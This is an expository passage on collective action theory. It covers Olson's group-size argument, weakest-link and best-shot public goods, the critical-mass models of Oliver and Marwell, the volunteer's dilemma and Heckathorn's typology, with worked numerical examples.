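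Robert Axelrod's work on the two-person game suggests how such arrangements might start. He studied tit for tat, a strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. In the version Schofield presents, each player gets 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If one cheats while the other cooperates, the cheat gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If each round is worth 90 per cent of the one before, a few people playing tit for tat will do better than a surrounding population of cheats as long as more than one in 21 of their encounters are with one another. A small cluster can therefore survive in a large population.

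Schofield doubted that this carried over to real groups. Axelrod's players stay with the same partner for a long time, and a cheat who could exploit one cooperator after another would do much better. The larger difficulty is that each person must know how the others have behaved and that they know how he has behaved. Schofield accepted Hardin's suggestion that chance dealings between pairs of people might spread this knowledge, but thought that a solution by convention became unlikely in large groups.

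Wang and Zudenkova (2014), in *A Rationale for Non-Monotonic Group-Size Effect in Repeated Provision of Public Goods*, model a group whose members interact repeatedly and are sometimes temporarily unable to contribute. They find that an additional member helps a relatively small group and harms a large one. The good in their model is non-rival, so growth can hurt a group even when newcomers take nothing from the other members.

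Conditional cooperation is only a partial reply to Olson, because he had already allowed for social pressure in small groups and in federations of them. A farmer who refuses to lend tools to a neighbour who neglects the canal is imposing a selective incentive by Olson's definition. Hardin added that such incentives can grow out of people's ordinary dealings, with no organization to design or pay for them.

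### The cost of organizing

The critics had less to say about Olson's third handicap, that large groups cost more to organize. In Chamberlin's model, members provide the good by giving separately, without organizing. That assumption is reasonable for a good that people can add to in small amounts, but not for a lobbying campaign that needs eight people to agree before anyone pays.

Organizing costs can make a good behave as if it were rival even when new members don't reduce anyone else's benefit. Suppose a good is worth 20 to each member and costs 15, but whoever buys it must first consult the whole group at a cost of 0.50 a person. In a group of eight, the buyer pays 19 and gains 1. In a group of twelve, he would pay 21, so he doesn't buy it, although the good itself still costs 15.

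Whether an organizer has to consult everyone depends on what the group wants. A firm that wants a tariff can hire a lobbyist without asking the rest of its industry, and the cost of bringing *k* firms together need not rise with the number of firms that don't take part. Firms that want to raise their price have to bring in nearly everyone. Olson's third handicap is therefore greatest for exclusive goods, where Chamberlin and Hardin also agreed with him about size.

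## 1983 to 1985: how contributions combine, and the first critical-mass model

Chamberlin and Hardin assumed that contributions add up, so that 10 units from one member produce as much of the good as 1 unit from each of ten members. That is wrong for some goods. A convoy sails at the speed of its slowest ship, and when several laboratories look for a vaccine, the best one they find may be the only one that matters.

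### Whose contribution counts

In 1983 the American economist Jack Hirshleifer compared three rules for how individual contributions determine the amount of a public good. Under the sum rule, the amount is the total of what members give. Under the weakest-link rule it is the smallest contribution, and under the best-shot rule the largest. His main illustration of the weakest link was Anarchia, an imaginary low-lying island where each citizen builds the dyke on his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke, so the height of that dyke determines how well the whole island is protected.

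Chamberlin's example shows how much the rule matters. Each person has an income of 100 and a payoff of √(*x*G), where *x* is what he spends on himself, but G is now the sum of the contributions, the smallest one or the largest one, depending on the rule. The table gives G, with its share of the best amount for the group in brackets.

| Members | Sum | Weakest link | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 50 (100%) | 50 (100%) | 50 (100%) |
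| **10** | 91 (18%) | 50 (100%) | 50 (10%) |
| **100** | 99 (2%) | 50 (100%) | 50 (1%) |

Under the weakest-link rule, if nine people give 50, the tenth does best to give 50 too, because giving less would lower his own protection and giving more would add nothing to it. Under the best-shot rule, once one person gives 50, the others give nothing, because a second gift is useless unless it is larger than the first. The giver gets a payoff of 50 and each of the others gets 71. The group falls further short of its best outcome than under the sum rule because the others could do better by paying one member to give more, but nobody has a reason to pay him.

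In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) therefore expected the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. Their experiments, in which players moved in turn, strongly confirmed this.

The 50 in the weakest-link column is the best of many possible outcomes. If everyone else gives 20, the tenth person does best to give 20, and the same holds for any common level up to 50. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to the earlier article, Hirshleifer (1985) still expected a group to end up at the top of this range.

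If members differ, the top of the range depends on the member willing to give least. Someone with an income of 20 would give at most 10, so nobody else on the island has a reason to give more than 10. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applies this to computer systems, whose reliability may depend on many programmers and administrators. He finds that if effort is harder for some people than for others, a larger group is more reliable under the sum rule, because it is more likely to include someone for whom effort is very easy. Under the weakest-link rule a larger group is less reliable, because it is more likely to include someone for whom effort is very hard.

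The island does not fit the weakest-link rule perfectly. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, points out that a nervous citizen can build a dyke round all of his own land, including the inland side. If two people each own half of a square island, a shared sea wall must be as long as four sides of the island. If one of them walls himself in, he builds three sides' length of wall and his neighbour needs only two more, for a total of five. The extra wall frees the nervous citizen from his neighbour's choice. A chain bridge whose users each look after one link fits the rule better, because nobody can cross on his own link alone.

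Most goods probably lie between the extremes. In the correction, Hirshleifer describes goods for which every contribution counts but the smaller ones count for more. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) calls these "weaker-link" goods and finds that they have only one equilibrium, meaning one set of contributions at which nobody would want to change only his own. The wide range of outcomes on Anarchia therefore depends on the extreme form of the rule.

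### Experiments on the weakest link

Hirshleifer's optimism about the weakest link holds up well in very small groups. In the standard experiment, which John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published in 1990, each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7 and receives

0.6 + 0.2 × (the smallest number anyone picked) − 0.1 × (his own number)

Each player gets 1.30 if everyone picks 7 and 0.70 if everyone picks 1, but a player who picks 7 while somebody else picks 1 gets 0.10.

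*Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game* (Cartwright, Gillet and van Vugt, 2013) reports that pairs usually reach the efficient outcome and groups of three also do well. In groups of four or more, choices typically fall quickly to the minimum.

A player who expects the others to pick either 7 or 1 should pick 7 only if the chance that all of them pick 7 is above 50 per cent. Suppose he thinks each of the others is 90 per cent likely to do so, independently of the rest. In a group of four the chance is 73 per cent, and in a group of seven it is 53 per cent. In a group of eight it drops to 48 per cent, and he should pick 1. Real groups fail at smaller sizes, presumably because players trust one another less and lose more trust after each disappointing round.

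Larger groups do worse here even though nobody can free ride. This supports Olson's conclusion but not his reasoning, because the players' problem is that they doubt one another. Hume's two neighbours with a meadow to drain were in the same position.

Groups can overcome some of this doubt. Cartwright and colleagues list experiments in which players did better after talking beforehand, after a temporary rise in the gains from coordinating, or when they had chosen to take part. In their own experiment, one member of a group of four chose publicly before the rest. Some groups did much better with such a leader, but payoffs stayed low in most groups, and it made no difference whether the leader had volunteered. Cartwright and colleagues attribute the low payoffs mostly to leaders choosing numbers that were too low. In another experiment they cite, a leader read out a speech urging everyone to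 coordinate, which worked in groups of two but not in groups of ten.

### What each further contribution adds

Even when contributions are equal, the first may add more or less to the good than the last. *A Theory of the Critical Mass* (Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira, 1985) centres on the production function, the relation between total contributions and the amount of the good they provide. Its example is a neighbourhood of 1,000 homes whose school the city plans to close. Closing it would cost each owner an average of $20,000 in property value, or $20 million in all. The owners could be certain of saving the school by spending $100,000 on a lawyer, and smaller sums would give them a smaller chance. The lawyer's fee, like the cost of the software that a whole department could use, does not depend on how many people benefit.

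Suppose the school is worth V to one owner, each unit of money costs her *k*, and a total of *r* gives a chance P(*r*) of saving it. If she pays alone, she gains VP(*r*) − *kr*. The slope of this is zero where

P′(*r*) = *k*/V

which is Olson's condition with a probability in place of an amount. If each unit adds less than the one before, this is the point at which she should stop. But if each unit adds more than the one before, it is the point at which her loss is greatest. From there every further unit reduces the loss, so she should give either nothing or as much as she can.

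Oliver and colleagues call the two kinds of production function decelerating and accelerating, and illustrate them with telephone calls about a pothole. In a middle-class district, the first call gives a 40 per cent chance of a repair, the second raises it to 70 per cent, and the next three to 80, 85 and 88 per cent. In a poor district with little influence, twenty calls give a 1 per cent chance, forty give 10 per cent and sixty give 90 per cent.

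If the repair is worth 90 to each resident and the time and trouble of a call amount to 3, residents of the middle-class district make four calls, because the fifth would be worth only 2.70 to the caller. In the poor district, each of the first twenty calls is worth about 0.05 to the caller on average, and each of the last twenty about 3.60. Many residents there would be willing to make the last call, but nobody starts because the early calls are worth less than the effort of making them.

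If every call added the same amount, one person's decision to call would not depend on whether others called. Calling would be worthwhile either from the start or never. Oliver and colleagues think this pattern is uncommon.

Pamela Oliver, Gerald Marwell and Ruy Teixeira assume that members decide one at a time, know how much others have already given, and give if their own gift is worth more to them than it costs. In their terms, a member's interest is what the good is worth to her, and her resources are what she is able to give. Olson and Chamberlin had mostly treated decisions as independent, but the sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold models of crowds had already assumed that people respond to how many others have acted.

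### Diminishing returns and the order of giving

Suppose three households each have 10 to give to a legal fund to save a school. The first 10 gives a 50 per cent chance of success, the second raises it to 80 per cent and the third to 95 per cent. Saving the school is worth 100 to household A, 40 to B and 25 to C. The table shows what each household would gain by giving when its turn comes, for two orders of giving.

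| Turn | Least interested first | Gain from giving | Most interested first | Gain from giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | C gives | 12.50 − 10 = 2.50 | A gives | 50 − 10 = 40 |
| **2** | B gives | 12 − 10 = 2 | B gives | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| **3** | A gives | 15 − 10 = 5 | C refuses | 3.75 − 10 = −6.25 |
| **Chance of saving the school** | 95% | | 80% | |

Only A cares enough to give the last 10, so the fund is largest if A waits. If A goes first, she spends her money on a step that C would have paid for.

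The most interested people usually do contribute first, though. Oliver and colleagues give the example of neighbourhood associations. Many residents want an association to exist, but few want it to do more than that. The people who would have liked to plant flowers in the median strip end up calling the meetings and keeping the books, so nobody plants the flowers. One remedy is for a large donor to promise to match smaller gifts, since she then gives nothing until less interested people have given. This order of contributions also helps explain what Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small.

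When resources are plentiful, the order hardly matters. In another version of the school example, $10,000 for a lawyer gives a 90 per cent chance of success, and the next $10,000 adds only two percentage points. An owner gains by giving towards the first $10,000 if the school is worth more than $11,111 to her, and towards the second only if it is worth more than $500,000. Oliver and colleagues suppose that interests follow a normal distribution with a mean of $20,000 and a standard deviation of $27,000. Then 630 of the 1,000 owners would give towards the first $10,000 and none towards the second. (So wide a distribution also gives about 230 owners a negative interest, which the theory rules out, but this barely affects the point.)

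If each of the 630 owners has $2,000, they could raise $1.26 million together, but the bill is $10,000, so five of them are enough. An owner with an interest of $20,000 gains $1,600 by being one of the five, because her $2,000 adds 18 percentage points to the chance of success, which is worth $3,600 to her. Like a member of Olson's privileged group, she gains more if somebody else pays instead. But she should still pay if she is convinced that the others will do nothing, unlike a member of a latent group.

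Economists often predict that such a group will stall while everyone waits. Oliver and colleagues are more hopeful, because a member who gains a lot from a good that takes little to provide may not mind if her contribution proves unnecessary. For example, many people ring the power company when the lights go out. Oliver and colleagues also observe that people take turns, such as when serving on a board or chairing a university department. In an earlier study, Oliver found that active members of neighbourhood organizations were less likely than token members to believe that their neighbours would act. That fits the theory, though active members may also have become pessimistic after doing most of the work.

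### Increasing returns and the cost of starting

Now suppose that four households have 10 each, and that the first 10 contributed gives a 5 per cent chance, the second raises it to 15 per cent, the third to 40 and the fourth to 100.

| Household | Interest | Chance before and after its gift | Gain from giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 210 | 0% → 5% | 10.50 − 10 = 0.50 |
| **B** | 110 | 5% → 15% | 11 − 10 = 1 |
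| **C** | 45 | 15% → 40% | 11.25 − 10 = 1.25 |
| **D** | 20 | 40% → 100% | 12 − 10 = 2 |

A is the only household that gains by giving first. Her gift makes giving worthwhile for B, B's gift makes it worthwhile for C, and C's makes it worthwhile for D. If A's interest were 190 instead of 210, her gift would be worth 9.50 to her and she would not give. The other three would then not give either, although saving the school would be worth 365 to the four households together and would cost 40.

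If the same 365 were spread evenly across the households, the first gift would be worth less than 5 to the household that made it, so none would give. With diminishing returns, equal households would at least have begun to give.

Resources also matter more than with diminishing returns. The smallest interest that makes an opening gift of *r* worthwhile is *r*/P(*r*). For a gift of 10 this is 10/0.05, or 200, but for a gift of 40 it is 40. If C had 40 to give, she could save the school by herself and be 5 better off, while A, with an interest of 190 and only 10 to give, would be right to refuse. A rich member may therefore act when a poor one who cares four times as much does not.

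Large differences in interest can also mean that one person gains by paying the whole cost alone. If a developer owned 50 of the 1,000 homes and was about to sell them, he would lose $1 million if the school closed, so he would be better off paying the full $100,000 himself. Oliver and colleagues cite a case from Hardin in which an industrialist was willing to pay $27,000 in campaign contributions for a tax change worth $15 million to him, although others stood to gain $150 million from it.

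Without such a member, a group needs a critical mass with enough interest and resources to pay the start-up cost. The term comes from physics, where it means the amount of radioactive material needed for a nuclear explosion. Oliver and colleagues think the comparison suits increasing returns best, because a few early contributions can set off many more, as they believe happens in mass protests and revolutions. With diminishing returns, the critical mass provides some of the good by itself, and others enjoy it. They contrast the Montgomery bus boycott, which involved very large numbers of people, with the 1954 Supreme Court ruling against segregated schools, which a few lawyers and complainants won for everyone. They did not measure the production function in either case, so the examples illustrate the theory but do not test it.

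Many goods show both patterns, with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat end. The most interested members pay for the start, and less interested members join once each gift makes a large difference. By the time returns diminish, those who might have cared enough to continue have already spent their money, so the effort tends to stop well short of what the group could have achieved.

### The simulations

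Oliver and colleagues used a computer to simulate a group of 1,000 that needs 100,000 units of a resource to be certain of getting its collective good. They used ten production functions, five decelerating and five accelerating. Each accelerating function had the same slopes as one of the decelerating functions, in reverse order.

For each function, they varied how interests and resources were spread across the group. These were equal for all members, or followed a normal or a skewed distribution. The program could also make the most interested members choose first or last, or assign them the most resources. Each member had ten chances to give, and everyone who would ever give always did so within those ten. They ran each combination at least ten times because the program drew members' interests and resources at random.

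With decelerating functions, the total was as much as 20 to 30 per cent lower when the most interested went first than when they went last. Random orders gave totals in between. Unequal resources did not change the average total, but they could make the total up to twice as variable. If the most interested were also the richest, the total was two to three times as large as with equal resources.

With accelerating production functions, rich members with a modest interest in the good often contributed when poor members with a strong interest did not. The first contributor might need an interest several hundred times as large as under the matching decelerating function.

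A simulation like this can't show how often real groups face either kind of function. It works out the consequences of rules the authors chose, and some of the exact figures depend on their decision to build each curve from ten straight segments. The order effect and the need for a starter do not depend on such details, since both appear in the examples with three and four households.

### Taking turns, knowing everything and looking ahead

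The model makes three assumptions that are easy to criticize. Members choose one at a time, know exactly what others have given, and ignore how their own contributions affect what others do next. Oliver and colleagues themselves call strict turn-taking unrealistic and say that the assumption of full information often is too.

If the four households had to choose at the same time, A's interest of 190 would no longer doom the school. If each expects the other three to give, each gains by giving, because the last 10 raises the chance from 40 to 100 per cent, which is worth at least 12 to each household. But if each expects the others to hold back, nobody gives. The households are in the same position as the players in the weakest-link experiments and may fail for the same reason. Oliver notes in her 1993 review that some scholars regard collective action in general as this kind of game rather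 than a prisoner's dilemma.

Poor information causes different problems depending on whether returns diminish or increase. With diminishing returns, someone who doesn't know that her neighbours have already rung about the pothole may make a call that adds almost nothing. With increasing returns, someone who doesn't know that others have given will think she is among the first, when a contribution achieves little, and refuse. The chain of contributions can therefore break even after A has started it.

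In the same article, Oliver and colleagues relax the assumption about foresight. Suppose an owner, Jones, would lose $30,000 if the school closed. On one of their accelerating functions, a $10,000 gift raises the chance of success by 1.56 percentage points, which is worth $468 to him, so giving it would leave him $9,532 worse off. If he knows that his gift will lead others to supply the remaining $90,000, giving leaves him $20,000 better off. Working out everybody's response in advance would be absurdly complicated, but Jones may only need to believe that somebody has to set an example.

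An agreement that binds nobody unless everyone pays has the same effect, like the organizer's offer to return the growers' money. Without such an agreement, Jones would need an interest of $641,026 to give his $10,000. If the members pledge $100,000 between them, any interest above $10,000 is enough. If they pledge only $80,000, which gives a 56 per cent chance of success, he needs an interest of $17,857.

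With diminishing returns, foresight can reduce the total raised. In the earlier example, household C gave first and ended up 13.75 better off than if the school had been certain to close. If C had refused, B and A would still have given, and C would have been 20 better off. The order that raises the most money therefore works only if C doesn't think ahead, or if someone like the matching donor makes refusal costly.

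Varian analysed two people with foresight who choose in turn, under the sum rule with diminishing returns. The first can give nothing and leave the other to contribute. If the more interested person goes first and the two have similar tastes, that person gives nothing, and the total is lower than if they had chosen simultaneously. Like Oliver and colleagues, Varian concludes that the less interested person should go first, but for a different reason. In his model the less interested person gives nothing, and the other then contributes the whole amount because there is no one left to rely on.

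## 1988 to 2001: why a larger group may need fewer contributors

The first critical-mass model fixed the interest group at 1,000 members, so it could not show what happens as a group grows. Oliver and Marwell took up that question in 1988, mostly for goods that cost the same however many people enjoy them. They argued that a larger group is more likely to get such a good and may need fewer contributors to do so.

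### One willing buyer in a hundred

Their first example is the fee for connecting a computer centre to BITNET, an early network that linked universities. One user has to pay the whole fee from her own research funds, and only one user in a hundred has the money and wants the connection enough to do so. If these users are spread randomly among centres, the chance that a centre with *n* users has none of them is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance that it has at least one is about 10 per cent with 10 users, 63 per cent with 100 and nearly 100 per cent with 1,000.

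The larger centre is more likely to include one of the rare users who will pay because it has more people, even though its users are no keener or richer on average. Size matters most for goods that a few people in a large population would buy. It makes no difference if the fee is so high that nobody would pay it, and little difference if it is so low that almost everybody would.

### The $125 software package

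Most goods need more than one contributor. In the second example, the users of a computer centre contribute to a $125 software package that everyone can use. The average user is willing to give $5. If all users are alike, it takes 25 contributors to buy the package, whether the centre has 100 users or 10,000.

Oliver and Marwell then let users differ in how much they would give, while keeping the average at $5. They tried a normal distribution, in which as many people give more than the average as give less, and a lognormal one, in which most people give a little less than the average and a few give much more. For each distribution they worked out how many users should be willing to give each amount, and counted down from the most generous until the total reached $125.

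| Users | Givers needed if all are alike | Normal distribution | Lognormal distribution | Largest gift, lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | 25 | 20 | 15 | $12 |
| **1,000** | 25 | 17 | 9 | $17 |
| **10,000** | 25 | 16 | 7 | $22 |

The reason is the same as in the BITNET example. A centre with 100 users probably has nobody who would give $20, while one with 10,000 users probably has several. The price is $125 at both centres, so the larger one can reach it with fewer contributors.

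The lognormal figures exaggerate the effect. Oliver and Marwell say that both distributions have a standard deviation of $1, but the probabilities they print for the lognormal one imply one of about $2.20. With a standard deviation of $1, the same method gives 20, 16 and 14 givers. The number still falls as the group grows, but by much less than the drop from 15 to 7, which depends on users differing a good deal.

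The figures are also the smallest numbers of people who could pay. They apply only if the most generous users give first and give all they are willing to. If users gave in random order, it would take about 25 users at a centre of any size.

Oliver and Marwell make the strong assumption that each person's willingness to give, whatever its motive, does not depend on how many others there are or what they give. In Chamberlin's model, by contrast, members give less when others give more. The software example avoids part of this difficulty because nobody gets anything until the total reaches $125, so a generous user cannot simply enjoy what others have already bought.

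A large group also has an advantage when the minimum cost is high. If each user would give $5, twenty users cannot buy the package even if all of them pay. A hundred users need to raise only a quarter of what they would be willing to give, and 10,000 need only a quarter of one per cent. Some small groups can persuade every member to contribute, but Oliver and Marwell think that bringing together a few contributors from a large interest group is more common and usually takes fewer resources.

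### When the cost rises with the number of users

The result reverses if each additional user raises the total cost. If the software costs $1.25 per user, a centre with 100 users still needs $125, which takes 15 contributors on the lognormal figures. A centre with 1,000 users needs $1,250, which takes at least 137.

The shared computer terminals described earlier are a worse case, because people in a larger department would want to give less towards a larger bill. Oliver and Marwell agree with Olson about such goods.

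The cost of many goods rises with the number of users, but less than in proportion. Oliver and Marwell say that larger groups are then more likely to do better if the cost rises slowly and if members' willingness to give is more unequal. On their lognormal figures, the top 15 givers can pay $200 instead of $125 when a centre grows from 100 users to 1,000, so the price can rise by 60 per cent before the larger centre needs more givers. On their normal figures, the top 20 givers can pay only $146, so the price can rise by 17 per cent.

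### Whether the large givers can find one another

Among 10,000 users, the seven who could buy the software together might not know one another. Oliver and Marwell give the example of a city with five people who would each give $1 million for a geology museum. If friendships were random, the five would probably never meet. But very rich people tend to know one another, political activists go to the same events, and the people a new expressway would harm most live along its route. When a good has jointness of supply, only the relationships within the critical mass matter, regardless of how many other people would benefit.

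Marwell, Oliver and Prahl (1988), in *Social Networks and Collective Action*, studied these relationships with a simulation. They imagined a city that has just required its employees to live within its limits. The 400 employees who live outside would all like an exemption. An organizer among them asks people she knows to sign an agreement that binds nobody unless enough people sign, like the growers' pledges for the flood barrier. Each signature she collects uses up some of her resources.

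Contributions that add up to 1 are certain to win the exemption. A smaller total *t* wins it with probability *t*<sup>1.2</sup>, so returns increase slightly. In the simplest version, each employee who signs contributes 0.06, and the exemption is worth 0.15 to him. Seventeen signatures make success certain, but an employee will sign if the chance of success is above 0.06/0.15, or 40 per cent. Eight signatures are enough to pass that threshold, since they give a 41 per cent chance, while seven give only 35 per cent.

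| Differences within the group | No agreement | Some chance of success | Certain success |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| **In number of people known** | 37% | 52% | 11% |
| **In people known, resources and interest** | 50% | 31% | 19% |

In the first row, everybody in a given group knows the same number of people, at most ten, so nobody can collect seventeen signatures. In the second row, a few employees know many more people than the others. The group needs only one person who knows enough colleagues, even if most employees know very few. The third row comes from 2,794 simulated groups, in which differences in resources and interest made both certain success and complete failure more common.

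The argument about the rare buyer applies to organizers too. If each employee has a 1 per cent chance of being able to organize an agreement, the chance that at least one of the 400 can is above 98 per cent.

Marwell and colleagues found that more ties between group members helped collective action, as they had expected. They also found, unexpectedly, that concentrating the ties in a few people helped in every comparison they made. Some of that second benefit may be an artefact, because they held constant the most common number of ties per person rather than the average, so adding a few very well-connected people also raised the total number of ties.

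They call their explanation selectivity. An organizer who can afford to approach only five people will choose the five who would give most, and will have better candidates among thirty acquaintances than among ten. For the same reason, the cost of approaching people mattered less when group members' resources were more unequal. A given rise in that cost reduced contributions about half as much in the most unequal groups as in the least unequal ones.

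Selectivity requires the organizer to know how much each person will give. In the simulation she knows this exactly, so no organizing drive fails. Marwell and colleagues acknowledge that if she knew nothing and had to ask people at random, selectivity would disappear, although a well-connected organizer would still help when most people knew too few others. In later work, included in their 1993 book *The Critical Mass in Collective Action*, Marwell and Oliver assumed that the more information the organizer gathered, the fewer people she could approach. The information helped her more when the group was more unequal.

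Other researchers found that social ties can also reduce contributions. In a 1993 model by the sociologist Roger Gould, people give a fraction of the average contribution of those they know. Suppose that fraction is half, and the best-connected member starts by giving 10. Someone who knows only her gives 5. Someone who also knows four people who have given nothing gives 1, half the average of 2. In Gould's model a few ties spread her example, but more ties eventually dilute it. Andreas Flache and Michael Macy found that close friends may also reward each other with approval instead of pressing each other to contribute.

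### Waiting for someone else

Even if ten users are each willing to pay the BITNET fee, all ten may wait for one of the others to pay it, so the number of willing people can exceed the number who contribute. Marwell and colleagues admit in a footnote that they ignored this possibility, which they consider a serious problem when people decide separately but a smaller one when they make an agreement.

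The sociologist Diekmann had already studied the problem on its own in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). One person can provide a good worth *b* to everyone by acting, at a personal cost of *c*. If *b* is 10 and *c* is 5, anyone who acts is sure to gain 5, while anyone who waits gains 10 if somebody else acts and nothing otherwise. Acting and waiting therefore have the same expected gain only if the chance that nobody else acts is one half.

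In a pair, this means that each person holds back half the time, so both hold back 25 per cent of the time. In a group of ten, the other nine must all hold back with probability one half, so each holds back about 93 per cent of the time, and all ten hold back 46 per cent of the time. In general, if *q* is the chance that one person holds back, *q*<sup>N−1</sup> equals *c*/*b*, and the chance that nobody acts is

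(*c*/*b*)<sup>N/(N−1)</sup>

As the group grows, this chance rises towards *c*/*b*, which is 50 per cent here. Each person expects to gain only 5, the same as he would get by acting.

To see how much this weakens Oliver and Marwell's argument, suppose the users willing to pay the BITNET fee know how many of them there are but cannot agree on which of them should pay.

| Users | At least one would pay | Someone pays if the fee is a tenth of its value to them | Someone pays if the fee is half of its value to them |
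|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| **100** | 63% | 63% | 56% |
| **1,000** | nearly 100% | 92% | 54% |

Growth from 10 users to 100 helps in both cases, because small centres mostly fail for lack of a willing contributor. Growth from 100 to 1,000 still helps when the fee is far below what the connection is worth, but hurts slightly when the fee is half of what it is worth. Oliver and Marwell's claim is therefore safest for goods that are worth much more to the critical mass than they cost.

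In their own reply to the objection, they use a good of this kind, getting power restored after a failure, which takes only a phone call. The power company nearly always gets several calls, and it gets more when the failure affects more homes.

Diekmann's calculation also treats everyone alike, as people who cannot tell who ought to act and so each leave the choice partly to chance. The game has other stable outcomes, in which one particular person always acts and everyone else relies on him. A group can reach one of these if its members know who has the largest stake, or if they take turns, so ties within the critical mass help here as well. According to *Let George Do It*, a later paper on the game, large groups that have overcome the problem are easy to find. Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke likewise cite theoretical and empirical studies in which larger groups do better.

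Sharing the work can also change the prediction. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025), each volunteer's burden shrinks as more people volunteer. If that burden is small enough to begin with, the chance of getting the good can rise with group size.

### Heckathorn: five situations, and the use of pressure

Diekmann's game is not a prisoner's dilemma. In *The Dynamics and Dilemmas of Collective Action*, the sociologist Heckathorn (1996) argued that collective action can take at least five forms, depending on how much the good is worth and how contributions combine. The two neighbours on the unlit lane can illustrate all five. A lamp still costs 6, and each neighbour can put up one lamp or none. If neither does, both get 0.

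| Situation | Value to each of one lamp | Value to each of two lamps | Each gets, if both put one up | If only one does: that neighbour, the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 4 | 8 | 2 | −2, 4 |
| **Assurance game** | 1 | 8 | 2 | −5, 1 |
| **Chicken game** | 7 | 8 | 2 | 1, 7 |
| **Privileged game** | 7 | 14 | 8 | 1, 7 |
| **Altruist's dilemma** | 2 | 4 | −2 | −4, 2 |

In the assurance game, each neighbour will put up a lamp if he is sure the other will. In the chicken game, each wants a lamp but would rather the other paid for it, as in Diekmann's problem. In the privileged game, each does best to put up a lamp whatever the other does, so there is no conflict, as in Olson's privileged group. In the altruist's dilemma, the lamps are not worth their cost, and if each neighbour puts one up as a favour to the other, both end up worse off. Heckathorn saw the same pattern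 in his own family, whose members thought they were spending too much on presents for one another.

Increasing returns tend to produce assurance games, and diminishing returns tend to produce chicken games. Heckathorn's scheme therefore implies that a group's main difficulty may be trust, coordination or bargaining over who contributes, and adding members need not affect all of these in the same way. Olson's argument and much of the reply to it focus on the prisoner's dilemma, which covers only some of these cases.

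He also questioned whether inequality helps, which the software result depends on. In *Collective Action and Group Heterogeneity*, Heckathorn (1993) compared groups whose members contribute voluntarily, groups whose members can press one another to contribute, and groups whose members can also press one another not to. According to Oliver and Marwell's 2001 review of the debate, *Whatever Happened to Critical Mass Theory?*, he found that when the average member cared little about the good, some inequality of interest helped all three. Further inequality kept helping the voluntary groups but reduced cooperation in the others, most of all where members could also press one another not to contribute.

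A likely reason is that members who care a great deal and members who care very little use pressure against each other. Oliver and Marwell's software buyers cannot do this. Nobody minds if someone else gives $22, so the many users who would give almost nothing do no harm. Members who cared as little could do harm in a union strike vote if members could punish those who took the other side.

Heckathorn also found that members often press others to contribute while contributing nothing themselves, which he called hypocritical compliance. Cooperation can start this way because pressing someone else may be easier than contributing.

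### Macy: members who learn from experience

In Oliver and Marwell's model, people calculate in advance whether contributing will benefit them. Michael Macy instead modeled people who repeat what has turned out well for them and change what has turned out badly. They also act partly by chance, so the same person in the same position may contribute on one occasion and not another.

Chance can start collective action even when calculation would lead nobody to give. In the earlier example of four households and a threatened school, nobody gave if household A's interest was 190. Suppose instead that each household, unhappy at the prospect of losing the school, gives at random half the time. All four will then give together about once in sixteen tries, and households that learn from success will be inclined to give again. If ten households had to act together, it would happen about once in a thousand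 tries. A lucky start therefore becomes much less likely as the number of contributors needed rises, but it doesn't depend on how many other people benefit. This supports Oliver and Marwell's emphasis on the size of the critical mass.

Macy's groups eventually settle into permanent contributors and permanent free riders. He also stressed that people need to be dissatisfied before they will experiment, and a model leaves this out if it counts "no good provided" as zero. Oliver and Marwell welcomed both points but complained that he had not compared people who learn with people who calculate on the same production function, so it was hard to tell how much difference learning made.

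Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome of Granovetter's threshold model easier to predict. In this model, each person acts once enough others have, so the whole chain can break if one person with the right threshold is missing. Randomness makes the outcome less sensitive to such accidents.

### What Oliver and Marwell concluded in 2001

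By 2001 Oliver and Marwell had found 223 articles that cited their work. About two thirds mentioned it only in passing, and only 19 described it in any detail or built on it. Their claim about group size was among the most cited and most misunderstood. They had not said that larger groups always do better. They wrote in their review that "there are no general principles of collective action", because the effect of size, or of anything else, depends on how contributions turn into the good. But they still denied that large groups are generally latent.

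Oliver and Marwell also pointed out that small differences in assumptions can reverse a result. In their model, contributors can give part of what they have. Suppose instead that everyone must give everything or nothing, and that the user who would give $22 for the software has $500. She will give nothing, and the centre will lose its largest contributor. Some other modellers, who used an all-or-nothing rule, found that inequality of resources hurts collective action. Oliver and Marwell accept that this rule fits movements that ask recruits to give up all their possessions, but they think partial contributions are more common.

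Their largest concession was that agreements that bind nobody unless enough people sign had found little empirical support. The evidence suggested instead that people take others' actions as a signal, or act because they expect to influence what others do next. They also admitted that hardly any of the models, including their own, had been tested in detail against data. *Review of The Logic of Collective Action*, which covered the 1993 book together with Olson's, had made the same complaint, calling the 1993 book's neglect of existing experiments and field studies its main weakness.

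Oliver and Marwell had emphasized people with an unusually strong interest in the collective good. Susanne Lohmann, a political scientist, used data on the Leipzig demonstrations of 1989 to 1991 to challenge their view of who acts first, arguing that protest grew when moderates joined early. Oliver and Marwell replied that her model and data needed to be compared with other models and data, and still held that a fairly small group is often at the core of collective action.

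### How much the two sides agree

Olson had already granted in 1965 that inequality helps collective action. Hardin proved in 1982 that the efficacious subgroup is smaller in a more unequal group. Oliver and Marwell credit both for these points and then show that, in unequal groups, this subgroup can also shrink as the group grows.

Oliver and Marwell agree with Olson that thousands of isolated people will not provide a good by sending in small sums. They say that if everyone's interest or resources are equally small, collective action will generally not happen in a group of any size. Both sides also expect a few members to do most of the work while others free ride, which Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small. In the software example, seven people pay for 10,000.

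Olson doubted that large groups often contain such people, or that those people can easily find one another. Oliver and Marwell were more hopeful on both points, at least about lobbying and campaigning.

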